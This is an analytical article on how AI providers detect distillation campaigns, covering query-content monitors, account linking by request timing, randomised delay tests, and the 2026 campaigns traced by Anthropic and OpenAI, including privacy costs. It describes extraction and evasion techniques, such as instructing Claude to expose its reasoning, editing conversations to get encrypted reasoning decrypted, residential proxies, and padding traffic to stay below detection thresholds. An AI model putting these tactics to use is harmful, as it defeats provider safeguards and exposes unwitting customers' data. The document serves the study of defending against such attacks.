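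A customer may already have been wrongly accused of distillation. KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, describes an anonymous post on the forum Hacker News in November 2026. The writer said that their company trained no models, but that Anthropic had accused it of distillation and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. They suspected that the accusation was triggered by automated tests that ran whenever the company changed its AI settings. But the writer didn't publish Anthropic's message, and Anthropic had not commented two days later. It isn't known whether the accusation was wrong or what evidence prompted it.

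Khilar advises providers to treat an alarm as a reason for human review, not as proof. This protects innocent customers from automatic bans, but a reviewer may have to read their queries. Liu and colleagues recommend limiting what the provider logs and giving customers a way to appeal.

The alarm goes to the provider's staff, so other customers would learn very little from it. However, Khilar warns that pooling everyone's queries could still create side channels.

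Relays are the hardest case because their accounts send real people's requests. If a relay's operator also saves the answers to train a model, the queries may be statistically identical to those of ordinary customers, and the limit of *α* / *π* would then apply. Anthropic reported that one network of more than 20,000 accounts mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Khilar didn't simulate a relay, so an account carrying many people's conversations might still look unusual in some other way.

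A provider could also test a suspicious group by slowing it down in randomly chosen weeks and checking whether other accounts take over its work. The random timing prevents a campaign from distorting the comparison in advance. In Khilar's simulations, the test caught every campaign that moved its work to other accounts, but it took twelve weeks and also flagged innocent teams that shared work in this way 82% to 98% of the time. In larger populations, the provider would have slowed down about 16 to 42 legitimate accounts for every campaign it detected.

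### How much can hide in ordinary traffic

A campaign that differs only slightly from ordinary traffic can escape notice for a while, but the evidence accumulates. Khilar uses a standard result for tests that continue until they reach a decision. The average number of weeks needed is about

ln(1/*α*) / *D*,

where *D* measures how much the scores in a week with the campaign differ from those in a week without it. With *α* at 1%, ln(1/*α*) is 4.6. If *D* is 1, detection takes about 4.6 weeks, and if the attacker reduces *D* to 0.5, it takes about 9.2.

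The same reasoning limits how many useful queries an attacker can hide. In WildChat, 1.48% of ordinary queries were similar to the maths questions that the attacker wanted answered. A campaign of 1,640 queries a week sends 19,680 in twelve weeks, and ordinary users would include about 291 maths questions in that many queries. The number of extra ones that the attacker can add without detection is about

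√(2*p*(1 − *p*) × *n* × ln(1/*α*)) = √(2 × 0.0148 × 0.9852 × 19,680 × 4.6) ≈ 51,

where *p* is the ordinary share and *n* is the total number of queries. Because of the square root, a campaign that ran four times as long could add only about twice as many.

The limit of 51 extra questions in three months, from which an attacker would learn very little, applies only if the provider already knows which accounts to watch and just has to decide whether they are running a campaign. Much larger campaigns escape when the provider has to find the accounts first. Khilar built one to be as hard to detect as possible. Half of its queries were about maths, or about 820 a week, compared with 24 in the same number of ordinary queries. By the same theory, a provider watching the right 50 accounts would need only three or four queries, on average, to recognise this campaign. The monitor, which had to find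 the accounts itself, caught it at most 4% of the time.

A campaign's accounts become harder to find as a service grows. In the tests on weekly traffic, the campaign controlled between 14% and 50% of the accounts. When Khilar reduced the share to 2.5% or less, no version of the monitor could detect campaigns usefully at an acceptable false alarm rate. On a service with 100,000 accounts, a campaign with 50 would control 0.05%. For a large provider, this weakness is more serious than missing padded campaigns, because even an undisguised campaign may control a tiny share of accounts.

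To study larger populations, Khilar combined accounts from different weeks and set the thresholds with hindsight, which a real provider couldn't do. With the plain matrix, the monitor caught every undisguised campaign among 250 accounts, 42% among 2,500 and none among 10,000. When Khilar scored the 50 colluding accounts directly, they still exceeded the threshold at every population size, so the evidence was in the queries but the monitor was picking out other groups.

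The monitor was much more useful when the provider already knew 30% of a campaign's accounts, for example from payment records or the timing of requests. Khilar could then add the 50 accounts whose deviations were most similar to those of the known accounts. This recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign in populations of 2,500 to 10,000 accounts, again with thresholds set in hindsight and the size of the campaign known. A campaign of 50 accounts would have only 35 left to find, so at least 15 of the accounts added would belong to innocent users.

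## Linking accounts by the timing of their requests

Software that spreads work over many accounts must assign each request to one of them, and those assignments leave patterns in the provider's logs. Anthropic noticed coordinated timing and shared payment methods across the accounts of one distillation campaign, and has its own tools for finding such groups. Khilar's *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, published in November 2026, describes a method that anyone can examine. It uses only the times when each request arrives and its answer finishes, and ignores the text.

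### Eight workers and forty keys

Suppose an attacker has 40 accounts and runs eight workers, which are copies of a program that sends a question, waits for the whole answer and then sends the next question. Each account has its own key, a code that identifies it in every request. The workers share one list of keys. For each request, a worker takes the next key on the list, starting again at the top after the fortieth.

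At most eight keys are active at any moment, because each worker has only one question open. The number also stays fairly steady, since a worker that finishes on one key soon starts on another. The total would vary more with forty unrelated customers, because sometimes many of them would be active at once and sometimes hardly any.

Khilar measures the difference with the occupancy ratio,

*R* = Var(*N*) / Σ Var(*X*ᵢ),

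where *X*ᵢ is the number of requests in progress on key *i*, *N* is the total for the group, and Var is the variance over time. For unrelated keys, the variance of the total equals the sum of the separate variances, so *R* is about 1. If the keys take turns, one tends to start as another stops. These changes cancel out in the total, and *R* falls below 1.

The table shows the calculation for two keys that are each active half the time.

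| Behaviour of the two keys | Total active at four typical moments | Variance of the total | Sum of the two variances | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Taking turns | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always active together | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

With eight workers and 40 keys, the answer depends on how busy the workers are. If each worker spends a share *p* of its time waiting for answers and picks one of *M* keys at random for each request, then

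*R* = (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p* / *M*).

When *p* is 80%, this gives 0.2 / 0.98 ≈ 0.2, so the total varies a fifth as much as it would for unrelated keys. In one live test, eight workers that picked keys at random scored 0.08, while random groups of 40 simulated people averaged 1.00.

When an attacker's workers go through a list of keys in order, keys next to each other are often active together, because the workers reach one just after the other, while keys far apart rarely are. Khilar could use these overlaps to reconstruct the order of the list, which would help an investigator predict which account the campaign will use next after a ban. The provider can also estimate the number of workers. If a group starts two requests a second, and a worker needs four seconds to get an answer and move on, there must be 2 × 4 = 8 workers.

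### From a few flagged accounts to a longer list

The method is most useful when the provider already knows some of the accounts. Khilar's content monitor, for example, identified 12% to 31% of a campaign's accounts. The provider can then rank all the other active accounts by how well their timing fits with that of the known ones, which Khilar calls the seed.

The timing of an account's requests can link it to the seed accounts in three ways. It may tend to be active when they are idle, as it would be if someone were rotating through keys. It may start requests just after answers end on the seed accounts, or the reverse, because a worker is moving between them. Or it may be active at the same times as the seed accounts.

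The provider can use timing to spot a worker moving between accounts. Suppose the seed accounts finish 300 answers in an hour, at well-separated times. The one-second periods after those answers cover 300 of the hour's 3,600 seconds, or one twelfth. An unrelated account that starts 60 requests in the hour should start about 5 of them in those periods. An account that starts 25 of them there probably shares workers with the seed accounts.

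The provider doesn't know in advance which of the three measures suits a campaign. The method therefore hides one seed account at a time, checks how highly each measure ranks it among the other accounts, and uses the measure that does best.

Khilar reports the quality of the final ranking as an AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen campaign account ranks above a randomly chosen unrelated one. If two campaign accounts come first and third in a list of four, a campaign account ranks above an unrelated one in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

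The live tests ran on a small language model with simulated customers. In a test with 742 keys, Khilar revealed 20% of each group's keys and ranked the rest after 20 minutes. The AUC was between 0.92 and 1.00 for four groups, three simulating campaigns and one simulating an honest company. When Khilar inserted the same kinds of group into logs of 1,611 to 3,069 real accounts, the AUC was between 0.94 and 1.00. Groups that divided their work in other ways were harder to complete. Several had an AUC between 0.64 and 0.81, and for one the ranking was no better than guessing.

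Even a high AUC can leave many innocent accounts near the top of a long list. With an AUC of 0.95 and 3,000 unrelated accounts, an average of 150 unrelated accounts (0.05 × 3,000) rank above each campaign account. In an earlier test with 703 keys, Khilar took as many top-ranked keys as the group contained and counted how many belonged to it. The share was 72% for one campaign, 59% for another and 29% for a third. A provider that banned everyone on such a list would ban many unrelated customers. Mistakes in the seed also make the ranking worse. When half of the seed accounts were wrong, the AUC fell by 0.05 to 0.15.

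### Testing a link with secret delays

Two accounts may seem connected because of something that affects everyone, such as a busy server that slows all answers at once. To rule this out, the provider can secretly toss a coin each time the model finishes an answer for a suspected account, and send the last part of the answer 150 milliseconds late if the coin lands on heads. A worker that waits for that answer before using another account will send its next request slightly later after heads than after tails, while the timing of an unrelated customer's requests won't depend on the coin.

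The provider compares how soon requests start on the other suspected accounts after heads and after tails. The difference is smaller than 150 milliseconds, because many of the requests it measures come from other workers. If the same worker sends 40% of the requests that start in the next second, the average shift is 0.4 × 150 = 60 milliseconds. The strength of the evidence, in standard deviations, is about

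*z* = *π* × *δ* × √*n* / (2*σ*),

where *π* is the same worker's share of the requests, *δ* is the delay, *n* is the number of answers, and *σ* is the ordinary variation in the waiting times. With *π* at 0.4, *δ* at 0.15 seconds and *σ* at 0.18 seconds, 600 answers give a *z* of about 4, which is very unlikely to be chance.

The provider can also directly calculate how likely chance alone is to produce a difference as large as the one it observed. It keeps the recorded traffic, randomly reassigns the heads and tails 1,999 times, and counts how often the reassigned flips produce a difference at least that large. If none do, the probability is 1 in 2,000, or 0.05%. The provider doesn't need to assume anything about how customers normally behave, because it flipped the original coins itself.

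In two live tests, Khilar split several groups of keys in half and checked whether the experiment could link the halves. It linked them at this 0.05% level for the groups whose workers moved promptly from key to key. Each test also included 50 groups of simulated people, none of which produced a result below 1%.

The experiment is far gentler than the slowdowns Khilar tested with the content monitor, which took twelve weeks, but it still makes the service worse for people who may have done nothing wrong. When Khilar applied it to everyone in the live tests, the average delay was 76 milliseconds. Someone reading the answer on a screen would hardly notice, because most of the text has already appeared. A program that waits for the end of each answer is held up for the full delay every time the coin lands on heads. If it sends 10,000 requests one after another, it will finish about 12 and a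 half minutes later. Khilar recommends delaying only accounts already under suspicion, which protects most customers but not those the provider suspects by mistake.

### Three hours of real traffic

Khilar could test the method on real customers because Nixon, Durbin and colleagues had released a log of 6.12 billion requests with *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026). The requests came from 314,970 users of Chutes, a platform that runs AI models for customers, between April 2025 and April 2026. The log identifies each user by an anonymous number and records each request's start and completion times and the lengths of the question and answer, but none of the text.

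Khilar took three separate hours from the log, used one to adjust the method, and ran it unchanged on the other two. The log doesn't record which accounts, if any, belong to campaigns, so Khilar added 11 artificial groups to each hour. The method identified how 10 of the 11 divided their work, and it flagged at most 4% of random groups of real accounts.

It also found two groups of real accounts that appear to be relays. In one hour, 46 accounts each completed between 183 and 191 requests, almost all to the same model. If the requests had been assigned at random, the counts would probably have ranged from about 160 to 215. Such even counts strongly suggest software that goes through a list of accounts in order, and the timing showed the same pattern. In another hour, 56 accounts each completed between 167 and 175 requests. Khilar found this second group only after repeating the search on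 the busier accounts alone.

The log doesn't show who ran either group, and Khilar doesn't claim that whoever did was doing anything wrong. A third group looked like a company testing AI models. Each of its 16 accounts completed exactly 273 requests and used a different model. The accounts were all active at the same moments instead of taking turns, and their occupancy ratio was 10.8.

Blind search, where the provider starts without any known accounts, mostly failed. It found the 46-account relay but missed an artificial campaign in all three hours. It failed even when Khilar narrowed the search to 500 real accounts. Simulations had predicted success within 24 minutes at that size, but the search found nothing after an hour in either of the two fresh samples.

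Blind search is slow because thousands of unrelated accounts produce many coincidences. The time it needs is roughly

*T* = *κ*² × *N* × *τ* / *θ*²,

where *N* is the number of accounts, *τ* is how long an account's activity typically stays similar to itself, *θ* is the strength of the campaign's pattern, and *κ* is a correction for real traffic. The 46-account relay had a strength of 6.8. With *κ* at 3.2 and *τ* at 5.3 seconds, the formula predicts that finding it among 3,014 accounts would take 59 minutes, and the search succeeded at 60. The artificial campaigns had a strength of only about 2.7, so they would have needed about six times as long. On a service with 100,000 active accounts, even the relay would take about 33 hours to find.

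Like content monitoring, timing analysis can't expose a campaign whose requests follow the same statistical pattern as those of unrelated customers. In Khilar's simulations, hiding this way reduced the campaign's speed by 39% to 45% when each account had strict limits and there were few workers, but had almost no effect on speed under looser limits. The method is therefore best suited to detecting campaigns that use ordinary software and make no special effort to disguise their timing.

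These results come from one researcher, and each sample of real traffic lasted only an hour. Khilar wrote down 68 predictions before the experiments, and 52 of them held.

### What the provider learns without reading anything

This method requires a provider to keep only an account number and two timestamps for each request, so it could delete the text much sooner than content monitoring would allow. The secret delays also reveal nothing to other customers because, unlike a refusal from Blacklight, a delay depends on a coin flip rather than on what somebody else asked.

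But timing shows only that accounts share software, not why. Khilar therefore recommends starting from an alarm that already points to extraction and having people review the results. Unless that first alarm comes from something like payment records, the provider will still have to examine queries to raise it. Staff may then read the queries of every account linked by timing, which would extend content monitoring to more people instead of replacing it.

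A company that spreads its own work over several keys looks just like a campaign. Khilar simulated such a company with four workers and ten keys. Its occupancy ratio was 0.097, compared with 0.096 for a campaign that used the same software. It was also the group whose remaining keys were easiest to find from a few known ones, with an AUC of 1.00. A provider can avoid mistaking the company for a campaign when all the keys belong to one billing account, because it knows who owns them. It can't when a team uses separately registered accounts or buys access through a reseller.

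People share work among accounts for many reasons. Nixon and colleagues suggest that some Chutes customers may do it to stay within the platform's usage limits. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026) examined 513 open-source projects that pass requests on to AI services, one of which checks the remaining allowance when it chooses an account. If ten innocent groups share software in this way for every campaign, only 1 in 11 groups that a blind search finds will be a campaign.

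When the accounts belong to a relay, the provider also links the requests of everyone who uses it. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) studied 20 relays that sold access to leading models and found that half charged at least the official price. Evidently, not all of their customers wanted a discount, and a relay also lets customers use several companies' models through one connection. An investigation of a relay would affect everyone who uses it.

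Timing can also reveal something about the queries. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded the sizes, directions and timing of encrypted data packets as users exchanged messages with language models. From these alone, they identified which of six kinds of question a user had asked, such as mathematics or programming, with 76.7% accuracy, compared with about 17% for random guessing. They used only 60 different questions, so accuracy might be lower in ordinary use. Their data was also much more detailed than the two times per request that Khilar needs. The provider gains little from such inferences because it can read the text, but they matter more if it shares its timing records with others.

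Sharing the records also lets others link the accounts. Khilar, who did not work for Chutes, found the two apparent relays using a public log with the names and text removed. Khilar did not try to identify the people behind the accounts, but someone who already knew who owned one account could use the same method to look for that person's other accounts.

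## How AI companies traced the distillation campaigns of 2026, and whose data they examined

Most public information about real distillation campaigns comes from the companies whose models the campaigns copied. Those companies hold the logs and have published totals and conclusions but little of the evidence behind them. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused seven Chinese companies of distilling them. OpenAI accused people working for one of the seven. Three US agencies named six companies, five of which were on Anthropic's list.

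### From 16 million exchanges to 151 million

MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February, and Moonshot AI for 3.4 million. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for about 150,000, or 1%. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

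Most of the campaigns in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) were much larger. The daily averages in the table assume that each campaign ran throughout the period given.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 864,000 |
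| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Not every exchange (one request and its answer) became training data. Zhipu, for instance, used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Anthropic gave no new totals for the other two companies, SenseTime and MiniMax. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax set up a relay through a shell company. The relay sells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so Anthropic concluded that its purpose was to collect those models' answers.

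*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already publicly accused Alibaba in late June, over activity between 22 April and 5 June. The September total includes activity in July, so the accusation apparently didn't end the campaign immediately.

Most of the companies wanted Claude's reasoning, which the model writes out before its final answer. Anthropic gives customers a summary and returns the full reasoning only in encrypted form. Alibaba made Claude write its reasoning into the visible answer by adding a fixed instruction to each request. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the encrypted reasoning and got Claude to turn it back into readable text in a new conversation.

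OpenAI found the same trick being used on its own models. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company traced the first activity to 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it counted 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users. By 28 July, when it stopped the operation, it had found 15,000 suspicious users. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but published no technical evidence, and it told Johnson that it was withholding further details for security reasons. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* adds that the operators had no direct access to other users' stored conversations.

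In September, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) made broader accusations in a joint advisory, *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (called Z.AI outside China). The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and judged that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

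Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have combined several campaigns into one, or meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. They also list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI lets anyone download it. These oddities are a reason not to rely on every item in the list, but they don't undermine the main accusation, which Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts partly support.

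### What tied the accounts together

Some campaigns used their accounts so heavily that a per-account detector might have noticed them, while others spread their requests very thinly across accounts. The table divides each campaign's published request count evenly among its accounts.

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Days | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba at its peak | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | 857 |
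| Zhipu, extracting reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 282 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarding its customers' requests | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |
| Campaign against OpenAI, 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 2 |

Six requests a day is close to the rate in Khilar's simulated campaigns. The provider could not distinguish such an account from an ordinary customer's by volume, so it has to find something that the accounts share.

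Payment records can help link accounts to each other. Anthropic noticed shared payment methods and coordinated timing in DeepSeek's first campaign. But Alibaba later paid with virtual cards, which can give each account a different card number, and registered with disposable email addresses.

Anthropic also compared IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. Fifty accounts that share an address may belong to one operator or to different people at a university. Alibaba made this evidence less useful by sending its requests through residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections so that it appears to come from ordinary households.

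The most specific identifications came from request metadata, the technical information that accompanies a request. Anthropic used it to trace some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers, and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic hasn't said which metadata it used, so the claim is hard to assess, but if it did, the people running the next campaign would know what to remove.

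The text of the prompts gave further evidence. Anthropic's example is a prompt telling the model to act as an expert data analyst and give insights supported by complete reasoning. Thousands of honest customers might write something similar. Anthropic became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. A provider has to compare the content of different customers' queries to see this pattern.

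Some of the evidence came from outside Anthropic's logs. The timing of MiniMax's campaign matched the company's public product plans, and other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own services.

Linking accounts to each other doesn't show who is using them. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool, where some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Shared payments or timing would identify the relay that runs such a pool, but Anthropic would need other evidence to decide which requests came from which company. Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, but it has not published an error rate for its account linking or the number of innocent accounts it investigated.

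The official advisory recommends some simpler checks, such as looking for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, or subscriptions with far more traffic than one person would normally produce. These checks might catch accounts like Alibaba's, but they would miss accounts that send six requests a day and would flag some honest customers who start with a large job.

### Defences that need only one conversation

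In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) announced that new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%, according to early evidence. The reduction was in "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", according to a quotation in Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), so distillers could still have collected as many final answers as before. The figure would also be too high if some distillers had switched to methods that Anthropic doesn't recognise.

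An attacker who gets only summaries of a model's reasoning trains a weaker model, but one that can still program well. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Anthropic trained one model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of it. The first solved 80.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming test, and the second solved 71.8%.

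One of the new methods, which Anthropic calls preserved thinking, blocks a common way of extracting Claude's reasoning. When a developer's program sends Claude a message, the answer comes with a block of encrypted reasoning. To continue the conversation, the program sends back the earlier messages and the block, so that Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning. An attacker could change the earlier messages before sending them back to get Claude to print the contents of the block.

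Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the service now checks that the messages, tools and standing instructions before the block are the same as when Claude produced it. If anything has changed, the request fails. Developers can choose instead to have the block removed, and Claude then answers without seeing it.

This check doesn't use other customers' queries, and opening more accounts doesn't help an attacker, because an edited conversation fails the check from any account. Anthropic doesn't have to choose between privacy and resistance to Sybil attacks, because it forbids a specific operation instead of looking for a pattern. The same approach wouldn't work for final answers, because customers have to be able to read them.

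The check applies to everyone on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on four other models it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, so older accounts are presumably more useful to a distiller. The check has also forced honest developers to change programs that shorten or edit old messages.

On several Claude models, only the account that created the reasoning, or another account in the same organisation, can read it. This makes it harder for a distiller to continue from new accounts after a ban. It also improves privacy, because someone who obtains another customer's transcript can't get Claude to reveal the reasoning inside it. OpenAI fixed a related bug that had let users decrypt reasoning from one conversation in another.

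### What a false positive rate of 0.1% means

Anthropic also uses classifiers to detect extraction attempts, such as a request to translate Claude's earlier reasoning into another language. 许 describes a two-stage classifier with a false positive rate below 0.1%. Anthropic hasn't explained the two stages in detail, but such designs usually run a check that takes little compute on every request and a more careful one on whatever the first flags. If the first stage flagged 2% of legitimate requests and the second cleared 95% of those, the overall false positive rate would be 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1%.

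At that rate, the classifier would wrongly block up to one in every 1,000 legitimate requests. A person who asks ten questions a day would be wrongly blocked about once every 100 days, while a program that sends 100,000 requests a day would be wrongly blocked about 100 times a day. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for requests blocked by any safeguard whose false positive rate is below 0.1%, so these customers also pay for the requests it blocks by mistake.

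The errors probably won't be spread evenly. With an average error rate of 0.1%, a developer who studies how models reason may still be blocked repeatedly, while someone who asks for recipes may never be blocked.

Customers also can't work out how likely they are to lose an account from the error rate for single requests alone. If a provider banned accounts after five flags, and each honest request had an independent 0.1% chance of being flagged, about 4 in 1,000 honest customers who had each sent 1,000 requests would be banned. Anthropic hasn't disclosed its rule for banning accounts, how many bans it later reversed, or what share of real extraction attempts the classifier catches.

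It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after an attack began. At Alibaba's peak rate, an account that lasted two hours would collect about 71 answers. Keeping up 3 million exchanges a day would then take about 42,000 new accounts a day instead of 3,500 lasting ones. Confirming the new accounts by phone would cost about $11,000 a day at the University of Cambridge's average US price, which a large company could afford. If each account needed a $30 verified identity, the cost would be about $1.3 million a day. Anthropic bans accounts that show signs of abuse and then fail its identity check.

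The table separates the measures that depend on other customers' data from those that don't.

| Measure | What the provider examines | Can other customers' data affect the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Linking by payments, addresses, metadata or timing | Records of many accounts | Yes |
| Searching for repeated prompts | The text of many accounts' queries | Yes |
| Tighter limits after repeated attempts | One account's history | No |
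| Extraction classifier | A request, or possibly a set of requests | Not disclosed |
| Preserved thinking | One conversation | No |
| Restricting reasoning to its own account | One block and the account that sends it | No |

The classifier's entry matters because customers can see its decisions. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable, it said that a weaker model would answer any request flagged as distillation and that the user would be told, according to a passage quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*. That notice reveals nothing about other users if the classifier judges each request alone, but if it also considers similar requests from other accounts, a snooper might learn something about them from the notice, as with Blacklight's refusals.

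No public evidence shows that any of these systems has leaked one customer's queries to another. The measures that clearly pool data lead mainly to bans and identity checks, which could have many causes and would reveal little to a snooper. But no outsider appears to have tested the systems for leaks, and the companies haven't published enough about the design for anyone to rule leaks out.

### People who didn't know they were using Claude

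The clearest privacy harm in these cases came from the accused companies. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded customers' requests to Claude while those customers thought they were using a Moonshot or DeepSeek model. DeepSeek selected users of certain coding tools, which it recognised from text in their requests. Xiaomi saved its customers' conversations and later replayed them to Claude.

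The customers had no reason to think that an American company would receive what they typed. The forwarded material included names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people, in at least a dozen languages. One engineer's requests contained working passwords or keys from several large Chinese companies. Another set of requests exposed access to a Russian government database. A third user, who Anthropic believes was connected to the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance records, drawn from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, of a single person who wasn't a customer of any AI model.

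Anthropic would have received all this even without investigating, but it could describe the contents only because its staff or software had examined them. Payment and network records might have been enough to ban the accounts, but Anthropic had to look at the conversations to learn which abilities the companies were copying and that the requests came from unsuspecting customers. It says the companies probably broke privacy laws and their own terms of service. It doesn't say how many employees saw the material, how long it will keep it, or whether it tried to warn the people concerned.

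Investigating one account can involve many people's conversations, as in another case from the same report. While looking into biological misuse, Anthropic found an account that had been used to write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus. The account belonged to a relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer had written the application in about an hour, and Anthropic had to separate the customers' conversations to attribute it to that customer.

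Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects. Some had possible military uses, but most were ordinary civilian science, and most of the researchers had done nothing alarming beyond getting around Anthropic's restrictions on where people may use Claude.

### How long companies keep queries, and who can read them

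Investigators can examine only what the company has stored. Under consumer terms introduced in August 2025, Anthropic keeps conversations for up to five years if the user allows it to train models on them, and for 30 days otherwise. If its safety systems flag a conversation, it may keep the conversation for up to two years and the score those systems give it for up to seven. In 2025, OpenAI's rules for developers let it keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Both companies allowed authorised staff to read conversations when investigating suspected violations. They revise these terms often, so the periods may have changed.

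A 30-day limit on keeping text makes a long campaign harder to reconstruct. Alibaba's exchanges ran over about 92 days, so a provider that deleted unflagged text after 30 days would never have such text from more than a third of that period at once. It could keep payment records and request times longer.

Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the provider normally doesn't store their prompts and answers after replying. A hospital or law firm may want this for ordinary confidentiality reasons. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but the provider can't later compare the text with other accounts. Anthropic found that researchers linked to hostile states had abused the arrangement to avoid scrutiny, and it argues that providing advanced biological abilities safely requires "the rudimentary observability provided by data retention".

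Anthropic also has a tool called Clio, which summarises how large numbers of people use Claude so that staff don't have to read individual conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described it in 2024. A language model first summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out private details. Clio then converts the summaries into lists of numbers, uses these to group similar summaries, and has a model write a title and description for each group. It discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and a model makes a final check for any remaining private information.

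Clio analyzes text pooled from many customers, which can reveal coordination between accounts. Tamkin and colleagues reported that it had found a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation had looked like a violation. The analysis excluded customers with zero data retention. Anthropic's reports on the 2026 campaigns don't mention Clio, so it may have played no part in tracing them.

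Clio protects privacy with layers of filtering that its designers tested, but it has no mathematical guarantee such as differential privacy. The minimum group size also works less well when one person's requests are spread over many accounts. If the minimum were 25 accounts and a relay sent one engineer's requests through 50, Clio would count 50 accounts and might describe that engineer's project as if it were a common use of Claude. The group would have passed the test meant to keep out individuals, though later checks might still remove the identifying details.

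### Sharing evidence between companies

A relay that loses its accounts with one provider can send its customers to another, so the companies have begun to share evidence. Anthropic gives technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. OpenAI gave information about its July campaign to groups including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. The NSA, CISA and the FBI want companies to go further and correlate activity across AI providers, cloud platforms and services that resell access to many models.

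An indicator is a detail that helps another company recognise the same operator. For a network of fake dating apps, Anthropic published website addresses, the apps' names and the IP address of a server that relayed their traffic. None of these details contains a customer's conversation. Anthropic privately gave Apple and Google further details, including the identities used to publish the apps.

Sharing such details is riskier for a relay's accounts than for a criminal's server, where it does little harm to anyone else. A residential proxy may give a campaign the IP address of a family who don't know their connection is being used. If one provider reports the address and another treats it as suspicious, the family could face an identity check from a company they have never dealt with. Sharing an email address or payment record could likewise lead other providers to suspect a wrongly accused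 customer.

To correlate activity across providers, companies could share either a short list of confirmed relay servers or large amounts of customer data. They haven't published the rules for these exchanges, such as whether they ever include the text of prompts, how long the recipient may keep the data, or how a customer could correct a mistake. A mistake in a shared list of accounts would have to be corrected everywhere the list had been sent.

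### Replies from China and objections at home

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US allegations on 9 September, the day before Anthropic published its report. The ministry said the allegations had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Anthropic and the agencies agree that distillation itself is legitimate. They object to false identities, stolen payment details and broken terms of service, which the ministry's defence of distillation doesn't address.

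The accused companies have said much less. Johnson asked Moonshot about OpenAI's accusation but printed no reply. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which covers the February accusations, includes no response from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax. The public therefore has only the accusers' version of what the logs contain, though the companies' silence doesn't confirm the accusations.

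Many commentators had little sympathy for Anthropic. Lichtenberg notes that the company paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries, and that it faced a separate case over material taken from Reddit. This is a fair point about who may train on whose work, but it has less bearing on whether the accounts were fraudulent, or on the privacy of people whose conversations Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded.

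*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) raises a different objection, urging policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they adopt new restrictions. The answer also affects how much monitoring is justified, and the companies reporting the threat have a commercial interest in the answer because distillation helps their competitors.

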